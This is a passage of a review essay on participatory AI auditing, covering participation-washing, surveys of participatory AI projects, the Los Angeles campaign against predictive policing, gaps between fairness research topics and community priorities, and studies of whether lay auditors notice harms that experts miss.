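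Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as consultation from participation as justice. In consultation, a project team briefly asks people for their views. Some cities, for example, require a workshop before they approve a building project, but the experts who run it may ignore what they hear. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this while they make their money by extracting data.

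One danger is participation-washing, which means presenting a project as participatory when the participants had no power over its decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from British colonial rule in 1920s Africa, when administrators governed through local chiefs and so made foreign rule look like local participation. It also quotes Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power lets those in power claim "that all sides were considered".

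One reply is that outsiders can check the label by asking which decisions the participants could have stopped. Sloane and colleagues also propose remedies, including consent, a way to opt out, pay, and a public database of failed attempts at participation. But pay deals only with the exploitation. A claimant paid well to label the office's training data would still have no say in whether the model stops people's payments.

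Cost is a harder problem, because a software company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra expense but would have to build a new partnership in each place. Sloane and colleagues expect the first participants' contributions to be diluted as the product spreads. These problems matter less for an audit of one office's system, where the people affected are at least in one place.

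### How seldom participants decide

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. They recorded what the participants had been able to influence:

| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
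| Participants had input into the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
| The project aimed to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

The sample partly explains the zero. A team that residents had persuaded not to use AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The sample also covers design projects, and audits might differ. But neither point explains why so few teams met with participants more than once.

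The interviews suggest some reasons. One researcher said that targets came from the top of the organisation and that putting participants' interests first meant fighting with management. Academics had to publish quickly and find money for students. Another interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Two hours may be better than nothing if they change something and nobody later cites them as proof that the community agreed.

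More time and an earlier start would fix much of this. One team in the sample designed social robots by interviewing people, developing ideas with them and taking the final designs back to the community. But none of the 80 papers described an early discussion with participants about what their role should be.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, is more encouraging. It maps 131 participatory AI projects, 95 from an existing collection and the rest from research and practice. The most common types of participation were community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), while only six projects were participatory audits. The survey also recorded every stage at which people took part, so a project could count more than once. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), and rarely in training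 models (16) or developing them (9).

The 10% and 65% figures for participants' influence over a project's purpose come from differently selected samples, so they do not show a rise of that size over three years. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, and many of the one-off consultations in the older sample would probably have failed that test. The searches were mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects were in the United States, Britain, Canada or Kenya. Mushkani therefore warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common each kind of participation is.

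The documentation also has gaps. Mushkani found no end date for 102 projects, although 79 were still active, and no named partner organisations for 36. The evidence for 25 projects received the lowest grade. The published counts show where in a project people took part, but not how often participants changed a decision. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) want governments to use participatory design, but concede in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that there is limited evidence that it leads to responsible AI.

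### The work of repairing someone else's system

Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a woman's payments, then invites her to spend three evenings explaining what went wrong. She now does part of the work of fixing a harm the office caused. She also has to learn enough about the office's model to question the experts, which Birhane and colleagues call an epistemic burden. Belonging to an affected group doesn't remove that burden by itself. In Chicago, a worker at an association that helps people after prison told researchers that Black or Brown designers couldn't fix a biased system without specific training in how such bias works.

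Some people respond by staying away. Munarini's *When no one shows up (at first)* describes a series of workshops on fairness in automated hiring. The one for AI practitioners drew 14 people. Ten people registered for another, intended for young people who weren't AI experts and might face discrimination in hiring, but only one was there at the start time. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes. Nobody was paid, but that may not explain the low turnout, because Munarini had no contact details for sending reminders and the other workshops were part of larger events. The four who came had a long and detailed discussion, and one later helped to run another session.

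Paying participants and asking less of them would both help. One project that Delgado and colleagues studied needed someone to allocate resources up to a hundred times a day, so participants trained models to make the choices for them. Delgado and colleagues are wary of using models in this way. In an audit, a model of a claimant's preferences would be of little use for finding a harm that no claimant had yet described.

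A better remedy is for the office to do whatever it can do alone. Its staff can use its own records to compare wrongful flags between districts and count the weeks people go without payment. Claimants would then be needed only to help decide what matters and to report harms missing from the files. They should also be free to decline, and the office shouldn't treat their absence as consent, because it has a duty to pay people correctly whether or not they come to a meeting.

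### When the owner chooses the topic and the timing

An organisation can run a generous, well-paid participatory process on a question that doesn't threaten it. The benefits office might invite claimants to improve the wording of its suspension letters just after renewing the contract for the model that triggers them. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described similar limits. Participants could often discuss only how to use AI, not whether to use it, and business needs or funders could determine who had to be included.

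Involving people before a public agency buys anything would help. Saxena and colleagues suggest that agencies write participation into their contracts with suppliers, for example by requiring workshops with residents. Amsterdam has been testing rules that require suppliers to show how they will engage citizens. But a contract can more easily require a company to hold a workshop than to listen to residents, so such requirements could reproduce the empty planning meetings that Sloane and colleagues describe.

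Companies can also co-opt well-run community projects. Birhane and colleagues discuss Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who built translation benchmarks for African languages. Its members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. A company with more data and computing power could still use their published work to build products that bring speakers of those languages little benefit.

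Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against this. In ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the data and benefit most from it. Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, count such refusal as a form of participation.

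The Māori speakers could bargain because they had something companies needed. Benefit claimants are in a weaker position, since the office already has their records and can run its model whether or not they cooperate.

### Refusal and the Los Angeles campaign

Refusal means declining to help design, test or oversee a system because one believes it shouldn't exist. People who take this position worry that an audit may legitimize a system they want gone. If the office fixes everything on the auditors' list, it can describe its fraud model as independently audited, and claimants who object to any automated fraud detection will find it harder to get their objections considered.

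Evidence of bias leaves open what to do about it. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a tool to forecast crime in the city and used it to study the police. They found that arrests rose with crime in wealthier neighbourhoods, while in poorer ones arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They proposed sending patrols where the need was greatest. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about this tool and the bias it had revealed. Some community workers saw the bias as a reason to reject such tools and put money into neighbourhoods instead. A police officer used the crime data to defend existing patrols: "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He also welcomed the tool's open code as a way to show he had nothing to hide.

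These interviews can't show how common each reaction is. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people and interviewed 18. Several of the 18 had never heard of the tool, and only two had been through the criminal justice system. No police force was using the tool. Of the campaigns over systems in use, the one in Los Angeles is the best documented in these sources.

The city's police began using two prediction programmes in 2011. PredPol, a commercial product, marked small areas where it expected crime over the next 12 hours. Operation LASER chose areas for extra patrols and also scored individuals. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the original scoring rules:

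- five points for being a gang member;
- five for being on parole or probation;
- five for any past arrest with a handgun;
- five for any violent crime on the person's record;
- one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, a term that none of the programme's documents defined.

Each police area was supposed to list at least 12 high scorers as "chronic offenders" and circulate their details to officers.

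The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group based in the Skid Row neighbourhood, wanted PredPol and Operation LASER abolished, but it also wanted them audited. In a petition on MoveOn, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, it demanded that the police dismantle the programmes at once and that the department's inspector general audit them to expose human rights violations.

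The coalition spoke at a public meeting in July 2018, and within weeks the police had stopped using the database of chronic offenders. The inspector general's audit, published the following March, found that police areas had chosen people for the database inconsistently and that most of those chosen had few or no recorded contacts with officers. The inspector general could not establish whether either programme, LASER or PredPol, reduced crime. Up to a third of the patrol time recorded in LASER zones came from cars parked at police buildings inside the zones. About three-quarters of visits to PredPol's locations lasted less than a minute.

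The inspector general recommended written rules, an appeals process, better records and independent evaluation, but didn't recommend ending either programme. The legitimation objection predicts this, since an auditor looking for faults tends to propose repairs.

Yet the police ended LASER a month later. A spokesman said the data was "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), and a member of the civilian commission said the programmes had eroded public trust. The police dropped PredPol in April 2020. The chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, but a coalition organiser told BuzzFeed News that the campaign was responsible. The budget explanation is a little odd, because the inspector general had reported a year earlier that the police were getting the software free. The terms may have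 changed since.

The campaign's effect is hard to separate from the audit's. The police abandoned the offender database before the audit was finished, which suggests they were responding to public pressure, but their later complaint about inconsistent data closely matched the auditor's findings. A reasonable reading is that the campaign made the programmes hard to defend and the audit gave the police a technical reason to stop. Without the campaign, the same audit might only have led the police to improve their paperwork.

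The Los Angeles police continued data-driven policing after they dropped PredPol. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, they announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing that same month. PredPol's maker renamed the product Geolitica and presented it as a tool for police accountability. The coalition quotes an email in which a law professor, a month after LASER ended, suggested that the police "pivot to a more police accountability focus". The coalition argues that reformers helped the police absorb the criticism and continue.

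The coalition has since become more hostile to official audits, writing that decades of civilian oversight and self-auditing have done nothing to reduce police power. But it published its own report, *The People's Audit*, in 2013, and its *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* says that data can sometimes be useful. It mainly objects to audits that help the police keep a programme going. Investigators could reduce the risk of this by including abolition among the possible recommendations from the start. Munarini's workshops included a similar step, "Question Zero", about whether a task needs AI at all.

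Refusal also raises the question of who speaks for a community. A researcher in Chicago told Ziosi and Pruss that people in neighbourhoods with a lot of violent crime ask for more police. A community organiser agreed that many older Black residents do, but said they do so because "it's the only tool they know". Both could be right about different residents. A group that campaigns to abolish a system therefore needs to show whose views it represents, just as an audit panel does.

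### Findings that the owner can ignore

Better audit design can't force a system's owner to act. Participants could ask for a veto, and an office that granted one would answer this objection for that audit. But granting a veto means giving up some power, and the offices most willing to do that are probably not the ones whose systems worry people most.

A law can require a system's owner to disclose information, but the owner may comply badly. In 2020 New York City ordered its police to publish the effects of their surveillance technology and their policies for using it. A watchdog group later complained that the police had refused to name suppliers and tools and had failed to assess bias properly, according to The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms*. An audit that relied on those disclosures would have had the same gaps, no matter how much control participants had over its questions.

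Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by a company or a separate body can't replace democratic institutions, especially where the state uses force. The same reasoning counts against giving participants a veto in some cases. If twenty claimants could switch off a system that an elected council had approved, other residents could fairly question the claimants' authority to do so.

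An alternative is to put the decision before elected representatives. By 2021, at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed laws for public oversight of police surveillance purchases, based on a campaign by civil liberties groups. Saxena and colleagues report that these laws slowed purchases and brought community leaders into the evaluations. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is more skeptical, and obtained emails in which an advocate of such a law assured the Los Angeles police that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". Residents can still vote against the politicians who approve a system, a power that no audit can give them.

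## How far research topics and community priorities differ

Critics say fairness researchers neglect what affected communities care about when choosing topics. Checking this means comparing the topics that papers cover with the concerns that people raise. Several teams have counted papers by topic, but evidence of people's concerns has to come from workshops, interviews and opinion surveys, most of which had other purposes.

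### Papers from 2018 to 2021

Two of the field's main conferences are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction and closing sections of 526 papers that the two published from 2018 to 2021. They labelled each paper in up to three ways:

- **Concreteness.** A concrete paper dealt with a technology in use, a specific group of people or a particular social setting. An abstract one relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics without any of these.
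- **Attention to unequal harm.** This was strong if unequal harm was the main subject, medium if it was a substantial part, and weak if the paper only touched on it. A paper that mentioned no effect on people was "agnostic", and one that handled the subject naively or harmfully was "inadequate".
- **Explicitness.** A paper that discussed unequal harm either named the groups affected or left them implied.

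Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers, and they agreed closely. Over the four years, 52% of papers were concrete and 40% mentioned no unequal harm, but both shares changed a lot:

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, both conferences | 41% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| No unequal harm mentioned, both conferences | 61% | 50% | 34% | 29% |
| No unequal harm mentioned, AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
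| No unequal harm mentioned, FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

The share fell from 61% to 29% partly because it halved at AIES and partly because FAccT, which had a lower share throughout, grew larger. FAccT's own share didn't fall, although its 2018 figure is based on only two of about 16 papers.

These figures are now dated, and they don't directly measure a mismatch in priorities. A researcher could audit a real hiring tool and name the groups it harms without knowing what job applicants worry about. Some papers also had little reason to mention unequal harm, since a paper on how to explain a model's output may not be about groups at all. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified FAccT papers from the same period and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability, with some overlap.

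### Newer counts

In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) classified 1,570 computer science and law papers based on their titles and abstracts. They did not count a paper as being about race if it only tested a method on the race column of the COMPAS data. About 10% of papers in 2023 focused on a specific group, up from 2–6% in 2017 to 2019. The share that focused on a particular application, such as health or hiring, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Most papers still focused on neither a specific group nor a particular application.

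Only eight papers in 15 years focused on disabled people. Lenders and Oloo cite work by Buyl and colleagues on hiring software, which suggests that general methods cannot be relied on to protect them. An applicant with poor sight may need more time for an online test, one with a history of illness may have gaps in their CV, and software that analyses video interviews may misinterpret the speech of one with a speech impairment. A correction that treats "disabled applicants" as one group could help only some of them.

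Papers can also centre on a group without involving anyone from it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 papers published up to September 2023 that prominently used the word "equity" or "inequity". In human-computer interaction, which studies how people use technology, 19% of the papers involved affected people or other stakeholders in design as a way to make technology more equitable. At fairness conferences, the figure was 7%, or about four of 61 papers.

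That comparison understates how often researchers listen to people, because Kim and colleagues separately categorised studies that only documented existing inequities, often through interviews. But these studies were also less common at fairness conferences (10% of papers, against 47%). The two fields also share few authors, as only six of more than 800 had papers in both halves of the review. Even studies that do consult people can recruit narrowly. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that most of the human-centred studies it reviewed recruited from specific industries, and many set participants tasks instead of asking about their experiences.

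The newest and largest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract, and found 254 focused on race. Three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, published 55% of these but only 2.5% of all the papers. Roughly one paper in 12 at the ethics conferences focused on race, compared with one in 600 at the other seven. A complaint that researchers ignore race therefore fits mainstream machine learning much better than it fits the ethics conferences.

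Silva and Oduro also found that research on AI safety, which they define around risks such as misuse and loss of control, had overtaken AI ethics. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Fairness researchers could therefore study discrimination more while the wider field studied it proportionally less.

The research is also concentrated geographically. Of the 692 papers on AI bias examined in *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), 49% had a first author based in the United States. Among papers on general fairness methods, which researchers elsewhere often borrow, the share was 58%. India, with more than a billion people, had 20. Fairness researchers mostly study Western populations, too. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) cites a count by Septiandri and colleagues in which 84% of FAccT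 papers studied only Western populations, compared with 37% at a conference on social media.

### Workshops near San Francisco

In the summer of 2016, Woodruff, Fox and colleagues held five workshops with 44 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the participants as Black, mixed-race, Hispanic or on low incomes. Each workshop lasted five hours, and the researchers later interviewed 11 of the participants.

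Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they had often experienced discrimination. They talked about police stopping them because of their race, shop staff following them, and employers treating them unfairly. A few had also recognised discrimination online. One participant, tired of advertisements for low-income loans and credit cards, said that companies had "already labeled me as the low income person".

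The researchers then presented three scenarios. In one, a newspaper's website showed ads for high-paid jobs to a man and ads for low-paid jobs to a woman. In another, a search engine's suggestions portrayed Black men and children as criminals. In the third, a restaurant app left out businesses in high-crime areas. Stereotyping upset participants most visibly, and they worried especially about children seeing it. Many wanted companies to check facts by hand, as a newspaper might, and to stop suggesting negative searches about individuals.

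Participants were much less interested in the subjects that dominate technical papers. They rarely or never brought up unrepresentative training data or software that is less accurate for some groups. They mostly regarded small percentage gaps between groups as natural and impossible to fix. When they looked for a cause, they tended to blame a lack of diversity among programmers, prejudiced internet users or the news media.

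This is the most direct evidence here that priorities differ, but it doesn't show that researchers' priorities are wrong. Woodruff and colleagues cite research arguing that small gaps can add up to large effects. The set-up also influenced the answers. The workshops took place at Google, which employed some of the researchers, and all three scenarios were about internet products. Participants might have cared more about accuracy if they had discussed a fraud model that stopped people's benefits.

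### Interviews about India

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) examines what fairness would mean somewhere with different institutions and divisions. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other specialists, all of whom had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years.

Several interviewees worried about surveillance. In some cities, Dalit sanitation workers, who are at the bottom of the caste order, have had to wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet because the camera might film them. A tracker that was more accurate or worked equally well for every caste wouldn't solve that problem.

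Interviewees also worried about how to get mistakes corrected. One said that when a central server stops someone's welfare payments, people don't know what has gone wrong or whom to ask. Local officials used to help with such problems, but automation had removed some of them from the process. Another interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay a ride-hailing driver electronically. The driver insisted on cash and then left, and the passenger had no way to report it.

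Interviewees also questioned the data that fairness metrics depend on. Half of India's population had no internet access. Women often borrowed phones, so one account might represent several people. In household surveys, men sometimes answered for women, and their answers were recorded as the women's own. Nearly all the interviewees discussed India's "reservations" as a local model of fairness. Reservations set aside a fixed share of places for disadvantaged groups, whereas the metric of equal selection rates gives each group the same chance of selection.

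The study is a weaker record of what communities want, because the interviewees were specialists speaking about those communities. Of the 36, eleven were computer scientists and only 24 lived in India. Sambasivan and colleagues chose experts because public-sector AI was still new in India, but a Dalit sanitation worker might put wages ahead of everything on the experts' list.

### Surveys of affected groups

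Larger surveys can reach people directly, but they usually ask what people think of AI, not what researchers should study. In November 2024, NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* asked British adults about eight uses of AI on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), the survey included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds.

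UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that police use of facial recognition concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the general population. People on lower incomes saw less benefit than richer people in every use of AI in the survey. Of the 3,513 respondents, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

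In the United States, transgender, non-binary and disabled people tend to view AI more negatively than members of dominant groups, according to research cited in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse to use generative AI. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) cites similar findings about transgender and non-binary people from Haimson and colleagues and from Ungless and colleagues. Negative views alone don't show which harms people have in mind. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies specific risks for disabled people, including bias when they use an AI system themselves, bias when somebody else uses one on data about them, and threats to privacy. But it is a policy submission, so it can't show how many disabled people share these concerns.

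Belonging to a minority doesn't reliably predict distrust of AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants and were more willing to adopt it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that earlier surveys found no consistent link between income or education and attitudes toward AI. These results are compatible with the British ones, since somebody might like chatbots and still fear police cameras. But they mean that general questions about AI don't reliably show what a community wants researchers to investigate.

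### Where the topics match

The table sets the main concerns beside the nearest available count of papers.

| Concern | Who raised it | Attention in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Police profiling and surveillance | Bay Area participants, specialists on India, Black and Asian people in Britain | Criminal justice is a popular subject, but Lenders and Oloo list only 12 of 1,570 papers under policing |
| Advertising aimed at poorer people | Bay Area participants | Lenders and Oloo list six papers on advertising of any kind |
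| Getting a mistake corrected | Specialists on India | 26% of FAccT papers to 2021 dealt with accountability, mostly through auditing tools and industry standards |
| Laws and regulation | The British public | Laufer and colleagues found little at FAccT on regulation or enforcement to 2021 |
| Caste and religion | Specialists on India | One of 138 FAccT papers from 2019 and 2020 engaged substantially with a non-Western country |
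| Disability | Accessibility specialists | Eight of 1,570 papers |

Research topics and community priorities match most clearly on race. Birhane and colleagues found that race and gender were by far the most commonly named characteristics of affected groups, and race was also central to the workshops and the British findings on facial recognition. Research topics and community priorities seem to differ most on disability, caste, and what happens after a system makes a mistake.

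None of these teams counted papers on whether a system should exist at all, so the table omits that question. Communities disagree about it. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wanted predictive policing abolished, but most of the Bay Area participants wanted companies to repair their products. Some researchers share the coalition's concern. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people connected with FAccT, one complained that the field tends to improve technologies incrementally without fundamentally questioning them.

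The number of papers on a subject is also an imperfect measure of its priority. Twelve good papers on policing could be more useful to residents than a hundred on new ways to equalise error rates. And researchers may want to study a subject but publish little on it because police forces and employers won't release the data.

### Measuring the gap directly

Few studies, if any, have asked both a community and researchers to rank the same questions, so the size of the gap has to be inferred from sources that differ in date, place and method. One study in Kim and colleagues' review came fairly close to such a comparison. Robertson and colleagues found that a school-assignment algorithm reflected the school district's values and not those of parents, but the district's officials weren't fairness researchers.

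Laufer and colleagues' survey gives a rough picture of researchers' priorities. Respondents rated five broad topics, and algorithm development scored well for intellectual merit but ranked behind three of the others as a priority for future work. That is odd for a conference dominated by machine learning, and it suggests that researchers don't always publish what they consider most important. The respondents also overlapped with affected communities, since 42% of those who answered the question said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group. But only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually critical.

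A better study could use the benefits office and have each participant pick ten research questions from a list of 40, half from claimants and half from papers on benefit systems. The list should include questions that researchers rarely publish on, such as how quickly the office corrects mistakes and whether it should score claimants at all. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) is a useful model for the last question, because its questionnaire asks who would gain and who would lose if a use of AI were banned or never developed. Investigators would invite claimants at random, look for people who had stopped claiming, and contact every researcher who had published on benefit systems.

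If two groups each chose their top ten at random from the same 40 questions, they would share 2.5 on average (10 × 10 ÷ 40). An overlap of two or three between claimants and researchers would therefore mean no more agreement than chance. An overlap of seven would be harder to interpret, but investigators could compare it with the overlap between two random sets of claimants, each as large as the group of researchers. If those sets also shared only about seven questions, the apparent gap between claimants and researchers could be due to who happened to take part. Disabled claimants and other smaller groups would need separate results.

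Claimants should vote before and after investigators explain how the model works and show them its error rates by district. If claimants ranked unequal error rates higher in the second vote, part of the original gap would have come from a lack of information rather than different values. Researchers should also vote again after reading claimants' accounts of what a suspension did to them.

Finally, investigators would sort the researchers' published papers under the same 40 questions, much as health researchers have compared patients' and clinicians' priorities with clinical trials. If researchers and claimants picked similar questions but the papers addressed different ones, the cause would probably be access to data, funding or peer review, and consulting more claimants would change little. If the researchers' own choices differed from the claimants', the case for giving claimants a say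 in what gets studied would be stronger.

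## Whether affected people find harms that experts miss

Claimants who shared all of the researchers' priorities might still notice harms that the researchers overlook. Supporters of participatory audits often treat this as established. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that users often discover harmful AI behaviour that experts miss. One of its examples is a study by Mack and colleagues, who asked disabled people to review AI-generated pictures. The reviewers noticed that the software tended to portray disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive wheelchair users.

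Such cases show that affected people sometimes notice a harm before experts do. To find out whether this happens regularly, researchers would have to give both groups the same system and the same amount of time, then check which of the reported harms were real. The recent studies of participatory auditing each leave out at least one of these steps. Some compared participants' answers with material experts had produced, and others made no comparison.

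### Lay ratings against researchers' ratings

For *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge AI systems that a government might use. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and accepted only those who could answer two questions about a short video on AI bias. Each participant read about up to three of 13 systems, rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, and ticked the groups that the system might harm. The researchers separately scored the severity of each system's likely harms, also from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results:

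| System | Researchers' severity score | Participants' average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |
| Allocating housing funds | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
| Monitoring student performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Balancing renewable energy supply | 2 | 3.13 |

Participants' ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each extra point of severity in the researchers' scores. On that trend, participants would rate the most severe system about half a point above the least severe one. Across the 12 systems with published ratings, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.5, or about 0.75 without the tool for evaluating teaching materials.

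The researchers thought that tool unlikely to cause direct harm, while participants rated it among the riskiest. Participants may have misunderstood it, or they may have noticed a real risk, since software that standardises lessons across schools could spread material that only one community values, much as the teachers in Hawai'i feared chatbots would. The study's results don't show which explanation is right. The "experts" were also the researchers themselves, not specialists in schools or immigration.

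The same problem affects the results on harmed groups. The researchers listed the groups that each system was likely to harm, and 81.5% of answers included at least one of them, but on average participants found only 51.6% of the listed groups. They usually recognised risks related to race and national origin but often missed those related to age and parenthood. Participants also ticked groups that appeared on none of the lists, such as veterans and married or unmarried people. Jackson and colleagues call these answers "false positives". Some were probably careless, but a housing programme could easily treat veterans or unmarried couples differently. When answers are scored against the researchers' lists, any harm the researchers missed counts as a participant's mistake. This method can measure how far lay people agree with researchers, but not whether they notice harms that researchers miss.

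Jackson and colleagues also report that noticing a bias often didn't lead participants to prioritise it. Participants identified veterans and parents more often as groups at risk than as groups the designers should focus on, and did the reverse for poorer people. These differences were small, the largest being 1.52 on a measure of departure from chance for which statisticians usually disregard values below about 2. The wording may also explain some of the gap, because participants could tick several groups as being at risk but were then asked who was most important.

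Gender, age, income, education and minority membership made no clear difference to the risk ratings. Jackson and colleagues infer that participatory audits should focus more on deliberation than on demographic representation. This inference goes further than their evidence, because participants read short descriptions of systems that might never affect them. Only five of the 130 people who answered the initial questionnaire were immigrants or refugees, for instance, so the study was unlikely to show what experience of an immigration office adds. All participants also saw sample answers from a fictional social worker before starting, which may have made their own answers more alike.

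### The limits of harm taxonomies

Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, held co-design workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. These participants had a closer connection to the systems, and none had AI expertise. One of the two systems was SPARRA, which the Scottish health service uses to predict who will need hospital treatment in the next year. The other was a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand their bonds with their carers.

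Participants readily identified possible impacts, including some that current harm taxonomies don't cover. Experts write these taxonomies, so an omission is some evidence that experts missed the impact. But a taxonomy has to fit many systems, and a doctor who spent an afternoon examining SPARRA might have thought of the same impacts. Fringi comes closer to a direct comparison in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), where she says that participants sometimes raised issues the developers didn't seem to have considered. This was an impression, and testing it would have meant giving the developers the same exercise.

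The participants found it much harder to say how to measure the impacts. For example, a patient can easily say she fears that a high SPARRA score will make doctors see her as a burden, but an auditor would have to turn that fear into something countable, such as whether doctors spend less time with patients after seeing a high score. Participants did better once the researchers gave them step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics.

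Participants also objected to the form of the audit. The researchers had concentrated on risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too, and they wanted a third option for impacts that were neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. If an early warning leads to a home visit that keeps someone out of hospital, an audit that records only harms will miss that benefit, which is the main reason for having the system.

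Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that fixed categories are flawed because audits tend to assume that members of a group agree about what is harmful and that their views stay the same. Cha imagines a chatbot that recommends food from a user's own culture. The user may like this at first and later see it as a stereotype, while another person of the same background never minds. Cha presents no new data. The argument fits chatbots that adapt to each user better than it fits a fraud model, because a claimant whose payments stop can't buy food, however she interprets the decision.

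In a preliminary study for WeAudit, 11 people looked for harmful pictures from an image generator without a list of possible harms. All of them struggled to explain what was wrong, even when they sensed a problem. A taxonomy gave them words and ideas, but some people checked only the first few examples in it, and one worried that having to fit an answer into a category could "stifle their creativity". Deng and colleagues eventually replaced the taxonomy with a collection of worked examples.

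### What users of a search engine noticed and overlooked

People can also miss a fault that is in front of them. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops of two and a half hours each in late 2025. The 21 participants were recruited on and around a university campus and received £40 each. They used a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. The search engine had two ranking methods, an older one that matched keywords and a newer one that used a neural network to estimate which articles fitted the meaning of the query.

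When participants searched for "famous doctor", the older method returned mostly irrelevant pages. It scored 0.09 out of 1 on a standard measure of whether the most relevant results come first, while the newer method scored 1. Participants agreed that the newer results were better, but they noticed that most of the people listed were dead, male and European. They also wanted to know how the software measured fame.

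Rezk and colleagues are right that the relevance score had hidden this, because that score ignores who the articles are about. But an expert looking for bias wouldn't rely on it. The copy of Wikipedia came from a research contest that scores rankings on how fairly they expose different groups, so specialists already had ways to measure such a skew. The facilitators had also given participants some idea of what to look for by showing them a search for "chemist" beforehand, in which the lack of women and ethnic minorities was one of the points of interest.

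In the final task, the researchers planted a fault. A biography of a woman named Helen Keaney normally came 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which moved it into the top five, the only results the search page showed. Participants initially accepted the list as genuine and became suspicious only after facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely at individual results.

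This evidence is valuable because the researchers knew the right answer and could see what participants missed. Rezk and colleagues attribute the failure to participants' trust in the newer method, which had just performed well. Participants may also have been looking for bias rather than tampering. Specialists might have done better, because Parry and colleagues had reported this weakness in the ranking software in 2024, but none attempted the task.

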